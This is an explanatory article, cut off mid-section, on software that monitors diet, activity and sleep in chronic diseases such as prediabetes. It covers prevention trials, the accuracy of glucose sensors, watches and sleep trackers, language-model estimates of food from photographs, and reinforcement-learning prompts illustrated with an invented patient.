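# Automated management of chronic disease: AI monitoring of diet, activity and sleep, its results and its risks

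## What is automated chronic disease management?

Automated chronic disease management uses software to do part of the work of managing a long-term illness. The software collects data on patients' diet, activity and sleep, interprets the data, then advises the patient, alerts a clinician or changes a treatment. The data come from phones, watches, scales, glucose sensors and the patient's own entries. Most of the evidence concerns type 2 diabetes and prediabetes, in which blood glucose is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Developers also apply these methods to high blood pressure, heart disease and poor sleep.

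Patients carry out most of the treatment of a chronic disease themselves. Asch, Muller and Volpp (2012), in *Automated Hovering in Health Care*, contrasted the few hours a year that a chronically ill person might spend with a doctor or nurse with the 5,000 other waking hours in which they decide what to eat, whether to use tobacco and whether to take their prescribed pills. Formal training fills little of this gap. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for ten hours of training in diabetes self-management and then two hours a year, and fewer than 10% of people referred for such training receive it, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2026). Health systems have tried sending nurses to patients' homes or staffing telephone and video services, but Asch and colleagues judged that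 the cost of staff made this hard to expand, which is the basic case for automating this support.

Diet, activity and sleep matter because they affect the same quantities that doctors try to control with drugs. In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Weight loss improves this response, and working muscles take up glucose even when insulin works badly. Eating less salt, losing weight and exercising regularly each lower blood pressure. High blood pressure and high glucose both damage arteries, so the same habits also affect heart disease. The evidence for sleep relies more on association. *Evaluation of the Predominant Dietary Pattern and Sleep Disorders* (2026) notes that people who sleep too little tend to eat worse, move less and gain more weight, but this does not show whether sleeping longer would reverse any of it. The American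 Heart Association still includes healthy sleep among its eight determinants of heart health.

### The loop from sensing to acting

Every automated chronic disease management system runs a similar loop. Sensors and patients supply data, which software converts into medically meaningful measures, such as minutes of brisk walking. The software then chooses a response, which may be to do nothing, and delivers any message, alarm or dose. A human takes over in situations the designers don't trust the software to handle. What the patient does next becomes new data.

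*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial example, Sweetch, a phone app that comes with a wireless scale. The app automatically records steps, sleep and waking times, location and calendar entries, and the user adds meals, medicines and any exercise the phone missed. The software then looks for what is keeping the user from acting. It treats a crowded calendar, for instance, as a lack of opportunity, and sends a different message than it would for a lack of motivation. After each message, it checks whether the user acted and adjusts the next one using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention" for a system that chooses when to send a prompt, and which one, based on the person's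 current situation.

Ruth, an invented patient, illustrates how the loop works. She is 58 and dispatches school buses. Her HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, was 6.0%, which is in the prediabetes range. She weighed 88.0 kg when she started using an app similar to Sweetch but with a nurse on call.

On Thursday at 6:30, Ruth's scale sends 85.1 kg to her phone, a loss of 3.3%. Her watch estimates that she slept five hours and forty minutes, compared with her usual seven hours, and has counted 90 minutes of brisk walking since Monday toward a weekly goal of 150. The app would usually suggest a half-hour walk before work, but she has ignored that suggestion the last four times and her calendar is full until noon, so it sends nothing. At 12:10, when her calendar is free, it suggests a fifteen-minute walk around the depot. She walks for twelve minutes, which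 the watch records, and the app becomes slightly more likely to send a midday prompt next time.

She enters her lunch but forgets her dinner, so the app records only about 700 calories for the day. A badly designed system would send her a message of congratulations. Later that evening she answers the weekly health questions and reports constant thirst and blurred vision, which can be signs that her glucose has risen into the diabetic range. The app is designed to stop coaching in this case and alert the nurse, who calls on Friday and books a blood test.

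### How much the software does alone

Without the nurse, the app could only have told Ruth to ring her doctor, and she might not have done it. The most useful way to sort these products is by where in the process a human is involved.

Some software, such as a step counter or a graph of glucose readings, only collects and displays data with a little interpretation, leaving every decision to the patient. Hybrid programmes combine software that monitors patients and makes suggestions with support from human coaches or clinicians. Most digital diabetes prevention courses work this way, and the American Diabetes Association holds that diabetes technology lowers HbA1c most effectively when it allows two-way communication between patients and their care team.

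In a fully automated programme, software alone gives the coaching or makes the decisions after enrolment. Such programmes are rarer than the marketing of "AI coaches" might suggest. When Abusamaan and colleagues planned their trial, Sweetch was the only commercial digital prevention course using AI that they knew of without human coaches. Sweetch's staff still contact new users to get them registered and help with scales that will not connect, so only the coaching is fully automated.

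The most automated systems change drug doses themselves. The established example is automated insulin delivery, in which a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump together adjust insulin without the patient choosing each dose. Ruth doesn't take insulin, so she doesn't need one. For people who do, mistakes carry a different kind of risk, because too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in glucose within hours, while a poor walking prompt wastes a lunch break.

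A programme's degree of automation has little to do with how complex its algorithm is. A fully automated programme can run on simple fixed rules, and a hybrid one can use an elaborate model whose output a human coach ignores. Trials of "AI" therefore need separate labels for the method and the human's role.

### The Diabetes Prevention Program

The benchmark for lifestyle coaching is a trial that used no AI, reported in *Reduction in the Incidence of Type 2 Diabetes* (Knowler, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2002). The researchers randomly assigned 3,234 American adults at high risk of diabetes to a placebo, the glucose-lowering drug metformin, or an intensive lifestyle programme. The lifestyle group aimed to lose at least 7% of their weight and do at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. Case managers taught them a 16-lesson course one to one over 24 weeks, then met them about once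 a month.

Over an average of 2.8 years, diabetes developed at a rate of 4.8 cases per 100 people per year in the lifestyle group, against 7.8 with metformin and 11.0 with placebo. The lifestyle programme cut incidence by 58% compared with placebo. At three years, an estimated 14.4% of the lifestyle group and 28.9% of the placebo group had diabetes, so about seven people (1 divided by 0.145, or 6.9) had to go through the programme to prevent one case in that time. The monitoring board found the evidence strong enough to end the trial a year early. The programme achieved these results even though only half the lifestyle group had reached the weight goal at 24 weeks, and 38% met it at their latest visit.

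Knowler and colleagues found the 58% reduction in people whose glucose was high both after fasting and two hours after a sugary drink, and who were at greater risk than many people with prediabetes today. Chen, Song and Xiang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, put the usual rate of progression at 5% to 10% a year. At 5%, the same reduction would mean treating about twelve people for three years to prevent one case. The gap between the groups also narrowed with time. After 15 years, 55% of the original lifestyle group had diabetes, compared with 56% of the metformin group and 62% of the placebo group, according to *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (2025). By then the investigators had offered a lifestyle programme to everyone, so the later figures do not measure how long the benefit would have lasted compared with no programme.

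The Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) now open to Americans is a scaled-down version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recognises courses with at least 16 sessions in the first six months and six more in the following six months, normally led by a trained coach. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% of US adults had received a referral and 2.4% of those eligible had taken part. Only 35% of those referred participated. The team also counted 2,147 recognised programmes, one for roughly every 45,000 adults with prediabetes, and only about 15% of rural counties had any.

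Medicare's own version has done worse. Medicare has covered the course in full since 2018, yet only 9,015 of some 5.2 million eligible people had joined by March 2024, or fewer than two in a thousand. In interviews for *Opportunities and Obstacles Associated With the Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program* (Turk, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025), 12 programme coordinators blamed the shortage of providers on slow approval, denied claims and low payment. Medicare is now testing self-paced online delivery, which CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Changes* authorises through 2029.

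Software could remove some of these barriers, since an app needs no meeting room and has no start date. It does less about an earlier barrier, lack of awareness. The CDC's *A U.S. Report Card* (2026) puts the number of American adults with prediabetes at 115.2 million, and eight in ten of them do not know they have it.

### Measures and terms in the trials

HbA1c measures how much glucose has stuck to the haemoglobin in red blood cells. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) counts 5.7% to 6.4% as prediabetes and 6.5% or more as diabetes. The World Health Organization has not endorsed the test for diagnosing prediabetes, and Chen and colleagues point out that it also sets a higher fasting glucose threshold (6.1 mmol/L, against the ADA's 5.6). A person can therefore be eligible for a prediabetes trial in one country but not in another.

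HbA1c reflects average glucose, so it can hide swings. A patient whose glucose rises sharply after meals and falls sharply at night may have the same result as one whose glucose barely changes. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a skin-worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes, shows these swings. The usual summary is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays within a target band, typically 70 to 180 mg/dL. Montana's health department lists a goal of more than 70% for people with diabetes, or nearly 17 hours a day, in *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*. The measure is less informative for someone like Ruth, whose glucose probably stays in that band nearly all day. Prevention trials mostly rely on weight and HbA1c instead.

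A trial's result also depends on what the control group received. Abusamaan and colleagues found that control groups in trials of digital prevention courses had often received only a single teaching session or some brief reading, so beating this kind of usual care shows only that an app is better than almost nothing. Their own trial compared Sweetch with referral to a coach-led DPP, and they made the coaching easier to get than it normally is by covering its cost and pausing enrolment when no course would start within 30 days.

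This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by no more than a margin set in advance, in this case 15 percentage points. The required sample size depends on that margin. If half the people in each group succeed, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* people is √(0.5/*n*). The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, and an 80% chance of keeping that limit inside the margin requires another 0.84 standard errors. Setting 2.49 × √(0.5/*n*) equal to 0.15 gives 138 people per group. The investigators enrolled 368 people in all, to allow for a quarter dropping out.

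A margin of 15 percentage points is generous if success is rare, and Abusamaan and colleagues expected only 30% to 40% of participants to succeed in practice. With 138 people per group, an app that brought 24% of its users to the target would still pass against coaches who managed 30%. Noninferiority also doesn't show whether the coaches themselves achieved much, which matters when many of their patients stop attending. The app passed the test, but the success rates in both groups matter as much as that result.

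That trial used a composite outcome, meaning that participants succeeded if they met any one of three targets: losing 5% of body weight, losing 4% and averaging 150 minutes of activity a week, or lowering HbA1c by 0.2 points. Ruth would qualify by losing 4.4 kg, or by lowering her HbA1c from 6.0% to 5.8% without losing any weight. Those are very different outcomes, and a 0.2-point change is close to the variation between two readings from the same person.

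Random variation in test readings contributes to regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme reading to have a more ordinary one next time. Suppose a woman's HbA1c is steady at 5.8%, but a single test may read 0.2 too high or too low. A programme that recruits people who read 6.0% or more will include her only if her test reads high. A year later she will read 5.8% on average, whether or not she used the app. A control group recruited in the same way shows the same fall, and subtracting it leaves the effect of the programme. In a noninferiority trial some of the problem remains, because chance successes in both groups make the two programmes look more alike than they are. Knowler and colleagues guarded against stray readings by requiring a second test before recording a case of diabetes.

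Studies without a control group lack this protection and are common in this field. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, searched for every study of AI-driven prevention published since 2015 and found eleven. Five compared the same people before and after the intervention, and one, the Sweetch trial, was randomised.

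## How accurately can devices measure diet, activity and sleep?

In a trial, a control group cancels out much of the measurement noise. An app that coaches one person has no control group, so if the person's watch misses an hour of sleep, the error carries into the advice. Researchers test a device by comparing its estimates with those of a slower, more expensive reference method. They need to know how large the error is and whether it tends to go in one direction, because averaging many readings reduces random error but not consistent bias.

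### Glucose sensors

A continuous glucose monitor has a thin filament under the skin, where an enzyme reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells. The reaction produces a small electric current, which software converts into an estimate of blood glucose. Glucose takes some minutes to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the estimate lags when levels change quickly. Validation studies compare the sensor with blood samples and report the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average gap between the two as a percentage of the blood value.

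Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, tested a Chinese sensor, the Yuwell CT3, on 71 adults with diabetes for 14 days and found a MARD of 9.1%. About 82% of readings fell within 15% of the blood value, or within 15 mg/dL when glucose was low. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* tested two versions of the widely sold FreeStyle Libre under harder conditions, in people with diabetes emergencies. The overall MARD was 10.8%, ranging from 7.7% when glucose was above 250 mg/dL to 13.9% when it was below 70, the usual threshold for low blood glucose. It was also higher on the first day of wear (13.6%) than afterwards (10.4%).

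The 13.9% figure for low glucose comes from only 65 pairs of readings. At a true glucose of 65 mg/dL, it amounts to an error of only about 9 mg/dL, but an error that small can still prevent an alarm. If the sensor shows 74, an alarm set at 70 won't sound.

The sensors in the emergency study read too high about as often as too low, so a two-week average is much more reliable than any single reading, but only while the patient keeps the same brand. *Continuous glucose monitoring using the FreeStyle Libre Pro iQ* compared two similar groups of people without the antibodies that mark early type 1 diabetes. Mean glucose was 11.6 mg/dL higher in the group wearing a Dexcom G6 than in the group wearing the Libre. Some of that gap could be real, because different people wore the two sensors. But the HbA1c estimated from the Dexcom was also typically 0.43 points above the laboratory result, while the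 Libre's estimate almost matched it. The Dexcom's error is more than twice the fall in HbA1c that counted as success in the Sweetch trial.

A single glucose sensor can produce two values for the same moment. The FreeStyle Libre 3 displays a current reading and automatically logs another. In *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3*, Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues (2025) found discrepancies between the two in 24 people who wore the sensor for 15 days. A doctor reviewing the log may therefore see a different number from the one the patient acted on.

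### Steps and energy expenditure

A fitness watch contains an accelerometer, which records movement in three directions, and an optical sensor, which shines light into the skin and records how much is reflected as blood pulses through. Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, built a basic wristband of this kind from $12.72 worth of parts. It samples movement about 34 times a second and reflected light 31 times a second. Devices estimate steps, calories and exercise minutes from data like these.

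The software counts steps by detecting the rhythm of a swinging arm, and researchers check the result against a human count. The software counts well during ordinary walking but badly when the wrist stays still, as when someone pushes a shopping trolley or leans on a walking frame. Energy expenditure is much harder to measure. The software estimates it from movement, heart rate, age, sex and weight, and researchers check the estimate against a mask or sealed room that measures the oxygen the person uses. The estimate can be wrong because two people with the same pulse can burn energy at quite different rates, and because cycling or lifting weights barely moves the wrist.

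Yang and Wang (2026), in *Digital health solutions for chronic disease physical activity management*, warn against treating a watch's output as an objective standard, because the wearing position, the algorithm version or a firmware update can change the estimate. A patient's recorded step count can therefore rise after an update even if the patient walks no more than before.

For a single walk, the error in calories is small in absolute terms. Brisk walking uses roughly 4 kcal per kilogram of body weight an hour, so Ruth's twelve-minute walk used about 68 kcal (85 kg × 4 × 0.2 hours), and a 30% error would be 20 kcal. Over a whole day she might burn 2,200 kcal, and an error of only 10% would be 220 kcal. An app that raises its users' food allowance to match the calories on their watch adds this error to the allowance.

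Gaps in the data are another problem. On a benchmark of noisy signals, a standard open-source algorithm gave a valid result for only 70% of segments, while the large language model (LLM) that Ahsan and colleagues used gave one for every segment. They call this share coverage and distinguish it from accuracy. Some points on a complete graph may be little better than guesses, even though it looks more reassuring than one with gaps.

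### Sleep

The reference method for measuring sleep is polysomnography, in which a person spends a night in a laboratory wearing sensors that record brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity, breathing and heart rate. A technician labels each 30-second stretch as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. A watch or ring estimates sleep from only movement and pulse. Consumer devices generally overestimate sleep because they count lying still as sleep, according to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025).

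*Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that the third-generation Oura Ring correctly labelled about 94% of the time that people were asleep but only about 74% of the time that they were awake. At those rates, if someone spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for seven, the ring would count 395 of the 420 minutes of sleep and wrongly add 16 of the 60 waking minutes. The total would be about 410 minutes, ten too few. If a person with insomnia sleeps for five of the eight hours, the ring would record about 329 minutes, 29 too many. If treatment then raised this person's sleep to seven hours, the ring would show a gain of about 81 minutes instead of 120. A device that looks accurate in good sleepers can therefore miss a third of the benefit in the patients who need treatment. It may miss more, since people with insomnia often lie still while awake.

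Devices measure sleep stages even less reliably. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025) measured agreement with polysomnography using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The Apple Watch Series 8 scored highest at 0.53, two Fitbits scored just over 0.4, and the Garmin Vivosmart 4 came last at 0.21. Human technicians scoring the same recording reach only about 0.75, so polysomnography is itself an imperfect reference. The ranking of devices also differs between studies. A 2023 comparison in 75 people, summarised in the guide to wearables, put the Apple Watch 8 in a lower band (0.2 to 0.4) than the Google, Samsung and Fitbit watches. A watch that reports too little deep sleep may be wrong, and the report can make the user anxious about their sleep.

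### What people say they eat

Most diet apps still depend on users to type in or select what they ate. The best check on these food diaries is doubly labelled water, which contains rare, heavier forms of hydrogen and oxygen. After a person drinks it, the hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers use the difference between the two rates to estimate how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and from that how much energy they burned. If the person's weight is stable, they must have eaten about the same amount of energy.

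Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, used those measurements to predict how much energy a person should need, which lets researchers identify implausible food diaries. When the team applied the equation to large national diet surveys from the UK and the US, the level of misreporting exceeded 27%, according to *Energy Underreporting in Low-Calorie and Carbohydrate-Restrictive Diets* (2025). The reported mix of nutrients also became more distorted as misreporting rose.

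*The swift study* (2026) found that 41% of 223 night-shift workers with overweight or obesity recorded less in a seven-day diary than they could plausibly have eaten. Their diaries averaged about 1,670 kcal a day, against 2,440 for the others, and had a higher share of protein and less alcohol. Those who under-reported also had a higher average body mass index (35.7 against 33.6). An app that relied on these diaries would find the fewest problems in the diets of some of the people who most needed to lose weight.

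A 20% error is enough to make a food diary useless for planning weight loss. If a man eats and burns 2,500 kcal a day, his weight is steady. But if he logs only 2,000, his app will calculate a daily deficit of 500 kcal, as in a typical weight-loss plan, and predict that he should be losing almost half a kilogram a week. A connected scale would reveal the mistake within a month or so, which is one reason a scale may be the most useful device in the programme.

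Diaries can still show a trend if the error stays constant. If the man always leaves out a fifth of his food and cuts his intake from 2,500 to 2,250 kcal, his log falls from 2,000 to 1,800. But the log also falls to 1,800 if he gets bored with logging and leaves out 28%, without eating any less. The app cannot tell from the diary alone whether he is eating less or recording less.

### Estimating food from a photograph

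Photographing a meal is less work than describing it, and *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that images can reduce under-reporting by up to 30%. Software must identify each food, estimate its weight and multiply that weight by the food's nutrients per gram. Multimodal LLMs, which accept images as well as text, can do all of this from one request. Researchers check the models' estimates against weighed food and nutrient tables.

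Fridolfsson and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 52 photographs. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet misestimated calories by about 36%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 64%. The larger the portion, the more all three underestimated it. ChatGPT put a 480 g serving of lentil curry at 255 g. Claude mistook scrambled eggs for pasta, which inflated the carbohydrate estimate nearly nineteenfold.

In tests, newer models' energy estimates are off by around 120 kcal a meal. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, recorded an average error of 123 kcal when the model had only a photograph. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, found errors of 117 kcal and 14 g of carbohydrate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,463 photographs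 of American meals. Estimates of salt were much worse, with typical errors of 34% to 64% across the models and sets of photographs, because salt is invisible. Photographs are therefore a poor guide for people trying to lower their blood pressure by eating less salt.

An error of 117 kcal per meal matters less if it is random than if it is always in the same direction. For someone who eats three meals a day, random errors add up to an expected error of about 117 × √3, or 200 kcal, in the daily total, and about 77 kcal a day in a weekly average. If the model underestimates every meal by 117 kcal, the error is 351 kcal a day, and averaging over more days doesn't reduce it. *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients* (2026) found no significant average difference between three recent models and the reference values, despite large errors on individual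 meals. This is encouraging for averages over a varied diet, but the errors may not cancel out for someone who regularly eats large portions, and the models can't count food that isn't photographed.

The weakest step is estimating how much food is on the plate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calorie estimates matched its own figures for protein, fat and carbohydrate to within 10 kcal in about 80% of Nakagawa and Yamamoto's Japanese meals, so the arithmetic was sound and the portion estimate was probably wrong. When Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues supplied the ingredients and amounts along with the photograph, ChatGPT-5's average error fell from 123 to 53 kcal. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026) later tested six models in *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation* and found that telling a model to act as a Japanese dietitian shifted its portion estimates.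 App users never see these instructions, so a developer could change the diet recorded for every user without their knowledge.

A photograph alone doesn't show how large a portion is, because a small plate close to the camera looks like a large one further away. Lian (2026), in *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, trained a model on 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes. On similar dishes from the same cafeteria, its average error was 25 g, less than half that of a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B. On three other sets of photographs, Lian's model was no better than Qwen, and on trays of Central Asian food it was worse than giving the same weight for every tray. An app's accuracy on its developer's own photographs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be in a patient's kitchen.

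Lian's model could still rank portions of an unfamiliar food by size, although counting the pixels the food occupied worked just as well. One photograph of the same food, labelled with the portion's weight, cut the error sharply. On studio photographs labelled with standard weights from a food database, the error fell to 28 g, from 68 g without any photographs from that set. Many people eat much the same breakfast every day, so an app could estimate portions much more accurately by asking users to weigh their usual meals once.

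### Carbohydrate estimates and insulin

People who inject insulin before meals often calculate the dose from the carbohydrate in the meal. An error of up to 10 g generally makes little difference, but one of about 20 g can push glucose too high or too low, according to Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*. If someone takes one unit of insulin for every 10 g, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL, a 20 g overestimate leads them to take two extra units. Their glucose would then fall to 60 mg/dL instead of settling at 140.

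Researchers tested 150 foods in Singapore against weighed portions. ChatGPT-5 had an average error of 8.7 g and came within 10 g for 69% of the foods. NutriDish, a specialist app that requires a reference object and photographs from two angles, had an average error of 5.9 g and came within 10 g for 81%. At ChatGPT-5's rate, a person eating three meals a day would get an estimate that was off by more than 10 g about once a day. Real meals would probably be harder to estimate, because the researchers excluded soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce, and 44 of the foods were packaged products that NutriDish may have recognised from its training data. On composite meals, NutriDish came within 10 g only 65% of the time.

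Carbohydrate estimates are more accurate when people provide the food weights themselves. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) typed in 124 meals with the quantity of each food, and ChatGPT-5's estimates were within 10 g for 98% of them. Even with the quantities provided, Claude 4 Sonnet had an average error of 6 g overall but 18.5 g on meals containing more than 50 g of carbohydrate.

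Averages also hide how much a model's estimates for the same photograph can vary. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a 2026 test on a diabetes technology site, sent each of 13 photographs to four models about 500 times per model, at their lowest randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's carbohydrate estimates for one paella ranged from 55 g to 484 g, a difference of 43 units of insulin at one unit per 10 g. Three of the models all estimated about 28 g for a cheese sandwich that contained 40 g. The confidence scores the models gave with each estimate had almost no relationship to accuracy.

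Only five of the 13 photographs had firm reference values, so the test is weak evidence for ranking the models. It is stronger evidence that a single answer can be far from a model's usual one. Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) photographed the same meals from different angles or with the dishes rearranged, and GPT-5.1's estimates changed more than those of the older GPT-4o. They suggest combining estimates from several photographs or repeated requests. This would remove some of the random variation, but it would not have corrected the sandwich estimate, which was 12 g too low in all 510 of one model's attempts.

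### Who gets the less accurate readings

Melanin absorbs much of the green light that most watches use to detect the pulse, so darker skin can return a weaker signal. This can affect heart rate readings and whatever the software derives from them, including calories and sleep stages. It shouldn't affect step counts, which come from movement, or glucose sensors, which use a chemical reaction. Differences in accuracy by skin tone are less well documented than other differences between groups, since validation studies usually report one average error per device.

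The clearest evidence on body size concerns diet. People who eat large portions under-report more in diaries, and estimates from photographs understate their intake the most. Accuracy also varies by cuisine. Claude Sonnet 4.6's protein estimates tracked the true values less closely for Japanese meals than for American ones, and Lian and colleagues note that developers have validated earlier carbohydrate apps mainly on Western and Nordic food.

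Illness or its treatment can change the signals a device measures, making its software's estimates less accurate. Beta blockers, common drugs for heart disease, slow the pulse, so a watch may underestimate how hard a patient is working. Studies of glucose sensors routinely enrol people with diabetes, but studies of other devices use more mixed groups. The 51 sleep studies in the smart-ring review included athletes, health workers and healthy adults as well as patients with chronic pain, dementia or disordered breathing. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*, tested a Huawei watch on people referred to a sleep clinic because few researchers had validated such devices in real clinical settings. Yang and Wang add that much of the evidence on wearables comes from relatively advantaged people who are comfortable with technology.

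### Trends, advice and doses

Step counts, total sleep and average glucose are good enough for tracking one person over time, as long as the person keeps the same device and its software doesn't change. Calorie totals from food diaries are good enough only when used with a scale. Minutes of deep sleep are not good enough, because device readings differ too much from laboratory measurements and from one device to another.

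Larger measurement errors are acceptable when mistaken advice would do little harm. Step data can support a suggestion to take a walk, and a photograph of a meal can support a suggestion to eat less rice. Neither a photograph nor a watch's calorie figure is accurate enough to set a daily calorie budget.

Of these measurements, only glucose from a sensor is good enough to guide insulin doses, and patients still need a finger-prick test when the reading doesn't match how they feel. Automated insulin delivery can work with an imperfect sensor partly because a new reading arrives every few minutes, so the algorithm can reduce the next small dose if the last one was too large. A carbohydrate estimate usually leads to one large injection, which can't be undone. Nakagawa and Yamamoto advise against relying solely on LLM estimates from photographs to count carbohydrates, and Diabettech reports that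 the UK's Diabetes Technology Network has ruled out general-purpose LLMs as autonomous insulin calculators. A photograph can give a patient a starting figure, but the patient should correct the portion size before using that figure to choose a dose.

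## How does the software turn data into advice or action?

The software uses data such as step counts to choose a response for the patient. The simplest systems follow rules written in advance. Others learn from each user's behaviour or predict how a meal will affect a patient's glucose, and the newest use an LLM to answer questions about the data. Many products combine these methods.

### Fixed rules

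A fixed rule has the form "if this happens, do that", and it stays the same until someone rewrites it. The rule that passed Ruth's thirst and blurred vision to a nurse is one. So are the rules in VALENTINE, a trial of text messages for people in cardiac rehabilitation, the supervised exercise that follows a heart attack or heart surgery. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) describes a library of 284 activity messages. The software narrowed these by time of day, weekday or weekend, weather and time since enrolment, then picked one at random. If snow or rain was forecast, it chose an indoor activity.

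Other rules are based on changes from the person's own normal. *SAGE*, a prototype sleep adviser built by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), checks the data once a day and sends a message only if something important has changed, such as a measure moving more than 30% from its seven-day average. This limits the number of alerts, but it can miss short nights and gradual declines. Ruth usually sleeps seven hours, so a night of 5 hours 40 minutes, 19% below normal, would not trigger a message. If she slept ten minutes less each night, she would be down to five hours after twelve nights, yet never more than 12% below the previous week's average, because the average would fall too. SAGE has a separate alert for a large sleep debt, which might catch this decline.

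Rules work well for safety alerts because a clinician can read every rule before a patient uses the system, and the same data always produce the same response. They are less suited to coaching, because a rule that triggers a suggestion to take a morning walk will keep triggering it even after the patient has ignored it many times.

### Learning from each response

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed choice with one that depends on past results. A designer has to define the state, which is the information the software has when it makes a choice, and the actions it can take, including doing nothing. The designer also has to define the reward, a number the software is designed to maximize.

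HeartSteps, a walking app, has one of the best documented algorithms of this type. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes the version used by 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure. The state included whether the person was available, because the app must send nothing at some moments, such as while someone is driving. When the person was available, the app could send a walking suggestion suited to the context or send nothing. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 counted as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This kept one long run from outweighing a week of short walks.

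Sweetch, the app in the diabetes prevention trial, follows the same scheme but adds a psychological model. According to Abusamaan and colleagues, its state includes age, gender and a log of app use, as well as the passive data from the phone and the user's own entries. The software groups these data into clusters and interprets them using COM-B, a behavioural science model in which a person needs capability, opportunity and motivation to act. For example, someone who doesn't know what counts as brisk walking lacks capability, so a message urging them to try harder would not help.

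The app then selects a technique that addresses the obstacle, such as setting a goal, planning when to act, giving feedback on progress or explaining the health consequences. The next message depends on whether the user acted on the last one. Users can turn notifications off but cannot set how many arrive or when.

Abusamaan and colleagues do not give a formula for the reward, which shapes what the app learns. If the reward is a walk within the hour, the app will learn which messages produce quick walks. Weight loss is closer to what the patient needs, but it shows up weeks later, after dozens of messages, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

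### A worked example: noon or evening?

HeartSteps uses a form of Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options while still learning about them. Suppose Ruth's app has prompted her ten times at noon and ten times in the evening, and she walked after three of the noon prompts and six of the evening ones.

The software represents the uncertainty about each success rate with a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1. It starts with Beta(1,1), in which every rate is equally likely. Each walk adds one to the first number, and each ignored prompt adds one to the second. Three walks and seven ignored prompts at noon give Beta(4,8), with an average of 4/12, or 33%. Six walks and four ignored prompts in the evening give Beta(7,5), with an average of 7/12, or 58%.

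To choose the next prompt, the app draws one random value from each curve and picks the option with the higher value. If it draws 0.41 for noon and 0.55 for evening, it sends the evening prompt. If Ruth ignores it, the evening curve becomes Beta(7,6) and its average drops to 54%.

The noon draw will be higher about 10% of the time, so roughly one prompt in ten would still go out at noon. These prompts test whether the poor noon record was bad luck. An app that always chose the time with the higher average might never try noon again after an unlucky start. As data accumulate, the curves narrow and the app tries the weaker time less often. After 100 prompts at each time with the same success rates, the noon draw would be higher fewer than one time in 10,000. If Ruth's shifts then changed and she was free only at noon, the app would take a long time to adjust unless its designers had given old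 results less weight.

This simple version has two weaknesses. The first is that it doesn't account for what Ruth would have done without the prompts. If she would walk her dog on six evenings out of ten anyway, the evening prompts achieved nothing, and the app has learned only when she walks. HeartSteps treats sending no prompt as an action too, so the software can compare steps after a prompt with steps after none.

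Chance can also make Ruth appear to prefer one time when she has no preference. If she had a 45% chance of walking after each prompt at either time, a gap of three or more walks between two sets of ten prompts would still turn up about one time in four. *Did we personalize?* proposes a resampling method to check whether apparent personalisation could have come from the algorithm's own randomness.

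### How fast prompts lose their effect

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant every time the app could send a message, rather than once as in an ordinary trial, so each participant supplies many comparisons between a prompt and no prompt. This is the natural way to test a just-in-time adaptive intervention, because it measures the effect of the prompt itself.

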